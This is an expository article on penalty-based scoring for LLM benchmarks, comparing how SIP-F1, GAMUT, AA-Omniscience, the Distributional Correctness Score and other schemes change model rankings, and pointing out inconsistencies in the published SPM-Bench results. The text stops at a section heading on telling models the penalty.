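The same principle works for select-all questions. Suppose each correct option selected earns 1/N, where N is the number of correct options, and each wrong one loses 1 divided by the number of wrong options. Random picks then average 0, and selecting everything scores 0. In the running example, a correct option earns 0.50 and a wrong one loses 0.25. The table compares this deduction with two larger ones.

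| Answer | SIP-F1 | Lose 0.25 per wrong option | Lose 0.50 | Lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative {A} | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Aggressive {A, B, C} | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gambling {A, B, C, D} | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong {C, D} | 0 | −0.50 | −1 | −2 |

Under all three deductions, a blank scores higher than a wholly wrong answer. With the smallest deduction, though, the aggressive answer still beats the conservative one, as it does under F1. The conservative answer scores higher only when the deduction for each wrong option is more than 0.50.

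For a list of N items, an answer with k correct items and no errors beats an answer with all N items plus one wrong one if the deduction is larger than (N − k)/N. That fraction is always below 1 when k is at least 1, so a deduction of 1 per wrong item ranks even a single correct item above any answer with an error, whatever the length of the list. No fixed Γ can do this. The deduction is harsh on long lists, since an answer naming the eight planets plus Pluto would score 0, the same as a blank.

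### GAMUT: contradictions cost more than omissions

GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta AI, subtracts points for false statements in long answers. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, assembled 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Each question comes with about 15 checks on the facts a complete answer should contain. A language model compares the answer with each check and gives one of four verdicts: the answer meets the check (1 point), partially meets it (0.5), misses it (0) or contradicts it (−2). The score is

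(met + 0.5 × partial − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partial + missing + 2 × contradicted)

Each contradiction counts as two checks in the denominator, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. A blank answer scores 0, while an answer that contradicts every check scores −1.

An answer that meets nine of ten checks and omits the tenth fact scores 9/10, or 0.90. If it contradicts the tenth check instead, it scores (9 − 2)/(9 + 2), or 0.64. The contradiction lowers the score by 0.36 from a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.10 for the omission.

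This also discourages guessing by a model that has few of the facts. If a false statement would contradict the tenth check, stating an uncertain fact raises the expected score only when the fact is at least 73% likely to be right. For a model that has none of the other nine facts, the threshold is still 65%, but it would be 0 under an F-measure.

Chen and colleagues write that a cautious answer outranks a confident but wrong one, which is true when the two differ only in whether they omit a fact or get it wrong. In other cases, as with Γ, the cautious answer has to be complete enough to rank higher. An answer that meets six of ten checks and omits the rest scores 0.60, less than the 0.64 for an answer that meets nine and contradicts the tenth.

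GAMUT calculates separate scores for essential facts, valuable additions and background, then weights them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An omission can therefore lower the total more than a falsehood. In an otherwise perfect answer, omitting one of six essential facts lowers the total by 0.10, while contradicting one of four background facts lowers it by 0.08.

The formula does not penalize a wrong item unless it contradicts a check. Some checks require a minimum number of items from a list, such as two of seven dishes, and Chen and colleagues say that naming a dish outside the list does not affect the score. A model could therefore pad its answer with several wrong dishes and keep its score, although Γ would penalize each one.

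Omissions were between 4 and 16 times as common as contradictions across the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%, and missed 29.2% of the checks while contradicting 4.1%. Llama 3.2 11B scored lowest, at 5.1%, and missed 68.3% while contradicting 8.3%.

Rare contradictions can still change a ranking. Qwen3-VL 235B met 39.4% of the checks and GPT-4o met 29.7%, but GPT-4o scored higher, 34.2% to 33.0%. GPT-4o contradicted 3.4% of the checks, and Qwen contradicted 8.7%. GPT-4o also leads, 28 to 26, when the formula is applied to each model's overall shares without the importance weights. In that calculation, Qwen would lead 45 to 36 if contradictions scored 0, as omissions do.

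*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 31 prompts about Saudi dialect and culture, including one about an expression that literally reads "blue the grocery" but means "dash to the shop and come back". A response earned points for meeting set criteria and lost points for every error it introduced, with no lower limit on its score.

Ten of the 124 responses had negative scores, lower than a blank would have received, and every model had at least one. The lowest, −44.8%, reduced GPT-5.6's average by 1.4 points compared with a blank, which is more than the 0.5 points by which it trailed the leader, Kimi K3. Scorers listed errors and assigned penalties after reading each response, so a score this low depends partly on how finely they divided its mistakes into separate errors.

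### AA-Omniscience: an index and a hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience applies a subtractive penalty to short factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the prompt tells models that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The main score is the Omniscience Index:

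index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partially correct answers and abstentions count as 0. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so guessing raises the expected index only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Know Your Limits* lists the same idea under the name "effective reliability" and cites work from 2022 that used it.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

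hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstained)

This is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 80% right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on the rest has a hallucination rate of 50%. With accuracy and the hallucination rate written as fractions, the three measures are related by

index = 100 × (accuracy − (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate)

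Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above 0, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation but consider it rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Accuracy and the index have often ranked different models first. The table shows the launch results from Jackson and colleagues, then two undated leaderboards from Artificial Analysis and the current one.

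| Leaderboard | Highest accuracy | Highest index |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high), 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| Later, including GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh), 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| Later, including GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 67% | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 |
| Current, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 67 |

The words in brackets are effort settings. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, which kept them out of the lead. GPT-5.5 came third on the index with 20, and its figures imply a hallucination rate of about 86%. At the top of the next leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 43, one point behind GPT-6 Astra.

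By September 2026, OpenAI's models had become less prone to guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

In October 2026, the company released version 1.1 and renamed the index "Net Score". According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

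Three effort settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take the top three places on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in the same order for both accuracy and Net Score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

Ranking the models by hallucination rate gives a very different order. Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and Net Score of 67 imply that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (high) have the lowest rates, at 4%. Fable's high accuracy leaves few questions on which it can lose points, but a model with a 4% hallucination rate could match its Net Score with an accuracy of only 68%.

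A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows little and rarely answers. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%.

Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its broader Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a correct answer can lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and abstains on 9%. If it instead abstains on 8% and gets the other 1% right, its accuracy rises to 80%. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20), although it has made no new mistakes. The Intelligence Index gains 0.10 points from the higher accuracy and loses 0.14 from the higher hallucination rate, while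 the Net Score rises by one point.

### Scoring how a model spreads its uncertainty

A flat penalty depends only on the answer a model chooses. In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Burns (2025) objects that such a penalty ignores how the model divides the remaining probability between wrong answers and "I don't know".

In Burns's example, C is correct and two models each give it a probability of 40%. One model puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both choose C, so a flat penalty gives each of them full marks. Burns proposes the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) instead:

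DCS = (probability of the correct answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The model that leans towards wrong answers scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or −0.188, while the one that leans towards abstaining scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or 0.116. Full confidence in the correct answer scores 1, full confidence in "I don't know" scores 0, and full confidence in wrong answers scores −1.

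Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 existing benchmarks and tested six small models that each fit on a single graphics card. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative DCS. The highest DCS was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral 7B scored about 0 when each wrong answer lost one point but −0.34 under DCS, so its choices looked much better than the probabilities they were based on.

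DCS is less convincing as an incentive. A model can raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence, although Burns argues that DCS encourages models to express genuine uncertainty. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one of two options. Reporting 60% and 40% gives an expected score of 0.60 × 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.04. Putting 100% on the likelier option gives 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. If no option is more than 50% likely, the best policy is to put 100% on "I don't know". A flat one-point penalty rewards the same all-or-nothing choices.

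Burns accepts that DCS is not a proper scoring rule, so a model doesn't always get its best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. Burns argues that because these questions have definite answers, an evaluation should measure trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities. That is a reasonable argument for using DCS to compare models that weren't trained on it, but training on DCS would reward a model for hiding the uncertainty that the score is meant to reveal.

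The score would also be harder to apply to lists, because it requires a probability for every possible answer. A select-all question with six options has 64 possible answers, including a blank one.

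## What the SPM-Bench results show

Xiao and colleagues report exact match, SPC and SIP-F1 for the models they tested on SPM-Bench. Omissions, wrong selections and blank answers affect these scores differently, so comparing them can show how a model tends to fail.

Each of the benchmark's 2,703 questions includes a microscope image from research published between 2023 and 2025. SPM stands for scanning probe microscopy, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it, but 1,513 of the images come from electron microscopes. In one sample question, two of the six statements are correct. One describes how interfering electron beams create contrast in an image, and the other describes how small changes in atomic spacing can reveal a material's composition.

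Language models did nearly all the work of making the questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote them from cropped images, excerpts from the papers and reference material. A second model judged each question on six criteria, including scientific consistency and the plausibility of the wrong options. Weak questions went through further rounds of revision. Four models also rated a sample of 200 questions. The reported mean rating is 4.08, but averaging the columns it summarises gives 4.28.

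Neither figure measures how often the answer key is right, because models can make the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions but got only 52.6% of them exactly right when it took the test. The key may still be right, because the model had the text of the papers when it wrote the questions. But it is unclear how many of the apparent mistakes are errors in the key, and a weight of 6 on wrong items increases the effect of such errors on the scores.

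### The published scores

Xiao and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper on 26 February 2026 and later added newer models. The table shows results from the current version, for models from early 2026 and before. The last column is SPC minus SIP-F1. Xiao and colleagues publish only the absolute value of this difference, and in two rows their figure differs from the table's by 0.001 because of rounding.

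| Model | Label | EM | SIP-F1 | SPC | SPC − SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wise | 0.793 | 0.936 | 0.912 | −0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wise | 0.734 | 0.908 | 0.876 | −0.032 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Wise | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.865 | −0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wise | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.831 | −0.032 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Wise | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.840 | −0.015 |
| GPT-5.2 | Wise | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.822 | +0.008 |
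| GPT-5.1 | Wise | 0.696 | 0.805 | 0.803 | −0.002 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Wise | 0.674 | 0.791 | 0.809 | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Aggressive | 0.658 | 0.790 | 0.819 | +0.029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Conservative | 0.654 | 0.762 | 0.795 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Conservative | 0.583 | 0.745 | 0.777 | +0.032 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Aggressive | 0.526 | 0.710 | 0.755 | +0.045 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | Aggressive | 0.489 | 0.676 | 0.718 | +0.042 |
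| Qwen-VL-Max | Aggressive | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.701 | +0.032 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Aggressive | 0.458 | 0.656 | 0.701 | +0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Gambling | 0.432 | 0.646 | 0.692 | +0.046 |
| GPT-5.5 | Conservative | 0.546 | 0.594 | 0.585 | −0.009 |

Which model ranks first depends on the score. On exact match, Qwen3.5-Plus leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.832 to 0.793. Qwen3.5-Plus is made by Alibaba, where Xiao and colleagues work. Under SIP-F1, Opus 4.7 leads with 0.936, and Sonnet 4.6 also moves ahead of Qwen3.5-Plus, which scores 0.881. GPT-5.5 drops from 12th on exact match to last on SIP-F1.

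SIP-F1 and exact match rank the models in mostly the same order. They put 10 of the 136 pairs of models in opposite orders, not counting one tie in exact match. Each of these pairs includes at least one of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other 13 models have the same order under both scores.

SIP-F1 also narrows the spread of scores among those 13 models. Their exact-match scores range from 0.432 to 0.832 and their SIP-F1 scores from 0.646 to 0.881, because partial credit raises the weaker models' scores most. Only GPT-5.5 averages below 0.6, and the other averages are spread fairly evenly up to 0.936, although Xiao and colleagues describe two clusters, with strong models near 1 and flawed ones below 0.6.

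### Scores higher than the formula allows

The three Claude models that change the order have SIP-F1 scores that the published formula can't produce. The limit of 0.6 + 0.4E on a model's average, where E is its exact-match score, gives Opus 4.7 at most

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.793 = 0.917

The published score is 0.936. Sonnet 4.6 has a limit of 0.894 and a published score of 0.908. Both differences are much too large to come from rounding.

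The real limit is even lower because each question has only six options. If at most five can be correct, the best imperfect answer selects four of the five correct options and no incorrect ones, which scores 0.533. Opus 4.6's score of 0.863 then also exceeds its limit, which is 0.858. Even if all six options could be correct, its limit would be 0.862, still below its score.

One possible explanation is that the calculation for these models left out the cutoff. The next table tests this by multiplying the partial credit in each published score by 0.6.

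| Model | Published SIP-F1 | Limit, any list length | Limit, up to five correct options | With the cutoff applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.879 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.908 | 0.894 | 0.876 | 0.838 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.796 |

With this change, Qwen3.5-Plus would also lead under SIP-F1, by 0.881 to 0.879. The difference amounts to about five of the 2,703 questions, so it would be fairer to call it a tie. Apart from GPT-5.5, the models would then rank in the same order under SIP-F1 as under exact match, except that SIP-F1 would separate the two that tie on exact match.

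A missing cutoff would also explain why SIP-F1 is higher than SPC for these three models but lower for the older Opus 4.5. With the cutoff applied, their SPC scores would be 0.033 to 0.038 above SIP-F1, close to the 0.032 gap for Opus 4.5. This is only a guess, because the exact-match scores could be wrong instead, or the columns could come from different runs.

The subject scores give some reason to doubt Opus 4.7's overall exact-match score of 0.793. Xiao and colleagues say that the model excels in crystal structure (0.73), defect engineering (0.72) and topology (0.71), and they report 0.51 for morphology, all measured by exact match. An overall score can't be higher than the best subject score, so 0.793 is possible only if Opus 4.7 did much better in a subject that they don't mention as a strength. GPT-5.2's subject scores run from about 0.69 to 0.76, which is consistent with its overall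 score of 0.706.

Opus 4.7 may still be the better model for someone who values partial answers. It leads Qwen3.5-Plus by 0.912 to 0.865 under SPC, which has no cutoff. But this lead also depends on the disputed exact-match results, because perfect answers make up most of the score.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The text says Xiao and colleagues tested 18 models, but the table has 17 rows. The missing model is probably Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which appears in the paper but not in the table. The text also gives 0.79 as the highest exact-match score, although Qwen3.5-Plus has 0.832.

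Xiao and colleagues say they sorted the original table by SIP-F1, but Qwen3.6-Plus is out of order. Its SIP-F1 is 0.790, yet it is listed between Kimi K2.5 (0.855) and GPT-5.2 (0.814). Its SPC score of 0.819 would fit there, so the two scores may have been swapped.

### What the personality labels measure

Xiao and colleagues use the absolute gap between SPC and SIP-F1 to diagnose a model's "reasoning personality". They interpret a wide gap as a sign that a model selects too many options, and a narrow one as a sign of restraint. The scores for single answers don't support this. When A and B are correct, the gaps are:

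| Answer | SPC | SIP-F1 | SPC − SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative {A} | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Aggressive {A, B, C} | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Gambling {A, B, C, D} | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| All wrong {C, D}, or blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Omitting correct options lowers SIP-F1 more than SPC. Selecting wrong options lowers SPC more, because SPC then gives no credit while SIP-F1 still gives some for the correct items. This holds for questions with up to five correct options, except that giving one of five earns 0.20 under both rules. The sign of the difference between the two scores therefore shows which kind of error has the larger effect, and this information is lost when only the absolute value is reported.

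The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a model gives 12 conservative answers and five aggressive ones, the conservative answers raise its SPC by 1.2 points relative to SIP-F1, and the aggressive ones lower it by the same amount. The resulting gap of 0 could be mistaken for perfect restraint. GPT-5.1 has the smallest gap in the table, 0.002, but that alone doesn't show that it rarely selects wrong options.

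Gemini 2.5 Flash Image has the "Gambling" label and the widest gap, 0.046, but its SPC is higher than its SIP-F1, which suggests that it left out correct options. Its SPC is also 0.260 higher than its exact-match score, and only incomplete answers with no wrong options can add that credit. Each of these answers earns at most 0.80, for choosing four of five correct options, so the model must have given them on at least 32.5% of all questions, which is at least 57% of its imperfect answers.

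Under the simplifying assumption that every question has exactly two correct options, each incomplete answer with no wrong options would earn 0.50. The share of questions with such answers would then be twice the difference between SPC and exact match. The remaining imperfect answers would contain a wrong option or be blank.

| Model | Label | Perfect | One correct option only | Wrong option or blank |
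|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Gambling | 43.2% | 52.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Aggressive | 52.6% | 45.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Conservative | 58.3% | 38.8% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Wise | 69.6% | 21.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Wise | 83.2% | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Conservative | 54.6% | 7.8% | 37.6% |

The real benchmark also has questions with one and three correct options, so these percentages are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that the "Gambling" and "Aggressive" models mostly stopped selecting options too early, and the "Wise" Qwen3.5-Plus selected wrong options more often than either.

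Qwen3.5-Plus must have included a wrong option in at least 4% of its answers, or about a quarter of its imperfect ones. Its SIP-F1 is 0.016 higher than its SPC, and under the published formula only answers with a wrong option can cause that. The 4% minimum follows because a single answer can add at most 0.375 to the difference. In the first version of the paper, Xiao and colleagues cited the same 0.016 gap when they wrote that the model produces "virtually zero" false positives.

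The labels don't follow consistently from the gap either. Four models have a gap of 0.032, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are labelled "Wise", Opus 4.5 "Conservative" and Qwen-VL-Max "Aggressive". The overall score predicts the labels better. "Wise" seems to mean little more than a high score, since all eight models with a SIP-F1 above 0.790 have that label and no other model does.

Xiao and colleagues also reversed their claim about which score is higher. They wrote in the first version that SPC is always higher than SIP-F1, but in the current one that SIP-F1 is at least as high as SPC. In the current table, SPC is higher for ten models and SIP-F1 for seven.

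### Why GPT-5.5 scored so low

GPT-5.5 has the lowest SPC and SIP-F1 in the table, although five models have lower exact-match scores. The unusual part is how little it earned when it wasn't perfect. Dividing the partial credit by the share of imperfect answers gives

(0.594 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) = 0.106

Qwen3.5-Plus has the next lowest figure, 0.292. Even a gambling answer with two correct and two wrong options scores 0.15, so many of GPT-5.5's imperfect answers probably scored 0.

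Blank answers might explain this. They score 0 under all three rules when a question has a correct option, so they would lower every score and leave the gap between SPC and SIP-F1 small. If we again assume that every question has two correct options, and that any partial credit not from conservative answers came from aggressive ones, about 31% of GPT-5.5's answers would have scored 0. If all of those were blank, GPT-5.5 would have answered 79% of the remaining questions perfectly, about the same rate as Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 on the full set.

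In that case the label "Conservative" could be right only if the model chose to leave the answers blank. A failed request, a response that hit the length limit or an answer in an unexpected format could have produced the same scores. Answers with only wrong options could have too, though that would be odd for a model that got more than half of the questions exactly right.

Errors in extracting answers from responses can meaningfully change scores. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) compared 13 versions of the grading software for MMAD, a benchmark of industrial images. Eleven versions used the last answer in a response, which matched the model's stated answer on all 1,666 items. The other two used the first answer, which differed from the stated answer on 15.9% of items and lowered the score for identical responses from 0.784 to 0.689. Another benchmark's grader searched for the exact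 words "The answer is X.", but most responses used a slightly different form.

These problems don't always change a ranking. When *Same Outputs, Different Scores* varied only how graders handled answers they couldn't read, it found no robust change in the order of models. GPT-5.5's low score could still be a grading problem if its answers were formatted differently from the other models' answers, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

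### Confidence and calibration

Xiao and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were and calculated expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by stated confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averages the differences.

The SPM-Bench paper describes calibration error and SIP-F1 as "orthogonal", or unrelated, but also says that the best models do well on both. If so, the two measures are related among these models. They could still differ, because a weak model can accurately report low confidence and a strong model can be overconfident.

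The paper gives average confidence for several models, which makes a rough check possible if "correct" means an exact match.

| Model | Average confidence | Exact match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.788 | 0.793 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.699 | 0.734 | −0.035 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.935 | 0.832 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 0.90 | 0.526 | about +0.37 |

Calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, so Gemini 3 Flash must have an error of at least about 0.37. But the error can be large even when that difference is small. Opus 4.7 could be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and its average confidence would still be close to its accuracy.

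Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest case of overconfidence in the paper. Xiao and colleagues also connect its confidence with selecting too many options, but its SPC and SIP-F1 scores suggest that it mostly selected too few. A model can be 90% confident in an answer that omits a correct option, so high confidence doesn't show whether it selected too many or too few.

### What the individual answers would settle

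By early December 2026, Xiao and colleagues had not published a third version or a correction. The paper's licence section describes a repository, but there was no working link to it.

Most of the open questions could be answered by releasing each model's selected options and the correct options for every benchmark question. This would be a small release, with about 46,000 short answers for the 17 models in the table. Anyone could then recalculate all three scores and check whether the cutoff is missing from the Claude results.

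Counts of correct, wrong and omitted options would also replace the personality labels with direct measurements, such as how many wrong options a model selects per question. They would show how many questions have three or more correct options. On those questions, a weight of 6 no longer ranks every cautious answer above a complete answer that includes a wrong option. Every model answered the same questions, so comparing Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-Plus question by question could show whether they really differ.

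Explaining GPT-5.5's result would also require the full responses. A reader could tell from the counts that an answer was blank, but not whether the model declined to answer or the grader failed to read its answer.

The same data could help find errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam research that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. A question stands out if strong models tend to miss it while weaker ones get it right.

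The audit found likely errors even in RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose creators had checked the examples by hand. One prompt required the word "aside" in the 15th sentence, but the response marked as correct had it in the fifth item of a list of notes. Some of the flagged mathematics questions were false alarms, so an expert would still have to check each flagged question in SPM-Bench against its image and source paper.

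## Do penalties change model rankings and behaviour?

If researchers apply a penalty to answers that models have already given, only the scores change. If they state the penalty in the prompt or train a model on it, the answers can change too.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) is a clear case of rescoring. It tests products that look up documents before answering and deducts four points for each wrong answer, but it gives the products only the questions, without mentioning the deduction. Their scores therefore reflect how often they decline to answer by default, not how well they follow scoring instructions.

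### When rescoring changes the order

Suppose each question has one answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses d points. A model that answers every question and gets a share a of them right scores

a − d × (1 − a) = (1 + d) × a − d

This score rises with accuracy whatever the size of d. If no model abstains, a penalty widens the gaps between models but can't change their order.

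For the order to change, the more accurate model must also give more wrong answers, which is possible only if the other model abstains more. The two models tie when

d = lead in correct answers / excess of wrong answers

Suppose one model gets 60% of questions right and 40% wrong, while another gets 54% right, gets 26% wrong and abstains on 20%. If each right answer earns one point, the models tie when each wrong answer loses 6/14 of a point, or about 0.43. With a deduction of a third of a point, the usual penalty for questions with four options, the first model leads by 46.7 to 45.3 points per 100 questions. With a deduction of one point, it trails by 20 to 28.

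When answers can be partly right, rescoring can reorder models even if none of them abstains. On SPM-Bench, for example, SIP-F1 and exact match order 10 of the 136 pairs of models differently. *INS-ActBench* is another example, because half credit for incomplete answers raised some models' scores much more than others' on its 1,149 case questions. The last column below estimates how many of each model's imperfect answers omitted correct options but included no wrong ones, assuming that an answer with a wrong option gets no credit.

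| Model | Exact match | With half credit | Share of imperfect answers that only omit options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5 | 69.5 | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6 | 62.1 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9 | 58.1 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3 | 57.5 | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.8 | 37.7 | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0 | 31.2 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 40.0 | 50% |
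| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7 | 30.6 | 33% |

With half credit, 3 of the 36 pairs of models change order. Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B overtakes both Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-14B.

*INS-ActBench* attributes the higher scores mainly to omissions, but the figures clearly support this only for Gemini and Qwen3.6-Plus. For GPT-5.5 and three of the weaker models, most imperfect answers must have contained a wrong option. If answers with wrong options can also earn half credit under the rule, the increase in scores can't distinguish omissions from wrong choices.

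The models also answered under a different rule from the one used to rescore them. Under the prompt's rule, any missing or extra option earned zero, so a model gained nothing by leaving out an uncertain option when its answer was otherwise incomplete. If the prompt had offered half credit, some models might have answered more cautiously.

### Six scoring schemes on 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested how much the choice of scoring scheme affects rankings. It gave 31 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each question had one correct option. The paper took six scoring schemes from education research:

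- **Negative marking:** the model answers or abstains, and a wrong answer loses a third of a point on a four-option question.
- **Confidence-based marking:** the model states low, medium or high confidence. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6.
- **Elimination:** the model lists the options it thinks are wrong. It earns the share of wrong options it lists, or 0 if it lists the correct one.
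- **Elimination with negative marking:** each wrong option listed earns 1/(n − 1) points, where n is the number of options, and listing the correct one loses 1 point.
- **Probabilities:** the model assigns a probability to every option.
- **Repeated attempts:** the model keeps answering until it is right, and earns less for each extra attempt.

The table shows the rank correlation between each scheme and plain accuracy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ARC figures come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its tables of ranks. Three models ran out of time on repeated attempts at SuperGPQA, so that figure covers 28 models.

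| Scheme | ARC | MMLU | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy, reworded prompt | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Elimination | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Elimination with negative marking | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Probabilities | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Repeated attempts | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Negative marking and confidence-based marking ranked models much as plain accuracy did. On ARC, they changed the rankings no more than rewording the prompt did. Many models score between 95% and 98% on ARC, so even a small change in score can move a model several places.

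Most of the negative-marking results are close to what models would score if they never abstained. On MMLU, where questions have four options, a model with accuracy a that never abstains would score (4a − 1)/3. The published score is within 0.02 of that value for 22 of the 31 models. GPT-5, for example, has an accuracy of 0.938, which gives a predicted score of 0.917, and its published score is 0.920.

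*Check The Scoreboard* found that most models rarely abstained on ARC and MMLU, but abstained more on SuperGPQA. GPT models were six of the ten that abstained least on ARC and MMLU, and six of the eight that abstained least on SuperGPQA. Command R+, an older Cohere model, abstained most on all three. Its MMLU score under negative marking was 0.618, below the predicted 0.668. Abstaining probably lowered its score, because on a four-option question it helps only when the chance of being right is below 25%.

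A deduction this small gives models little reason to abstain, so the stable rankings don't show that larger penalties would have little effect. In AA-Omniscience, which deducts a full point for each wrong answer, the penalty has often changed which model comes first.

Confidence-based marking preserves the order of the models for a similar reason. A model with accuracy a that always states high confidence scores 3a − 6 × (1 − a), or 9a − 6, which rises with accuracy. Most models mainly stated high confidence on ARC and MMLU. High confidence gives the best expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%, and medium confidence does so between 67% and 80%.

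The elimination schemes are closest to select-all questions, because the model can list several options. Elimination is standard partial credit applied to the wrong options instead of the right ones. On ARC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from a tie for first place to 18th under elimination. This suggests penalties could affect rankings more on list questions than on single-answer questions. But elimination also changes the task, so the penalty may not have caused the changes in ranking.

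Some of the largest changes probably came from prompts or answer formats. Llama 3.1 405B's MMLU score rose from 0.689 under plain accuracy to 0.796 under negative marking. Its answers must have changed, because a penalty can only lower the score of a given set of answers. Rewording the plain-accuracy prompt raised the score almost as much, to 0.794. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of ARC questions correctly but scored 0 when it had to give probabilities, most likely because the grader couldn't parse its output.

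Each prompt stated its own scoring rule, so the correlations reflect both the change in scoring formula and changes in the models' answers. Applying the negative-marking formula to the answers given under the plain-accuracy rule would separate the two effects, but without abstentions the ranking would stay the same.

### Telling models the penalty

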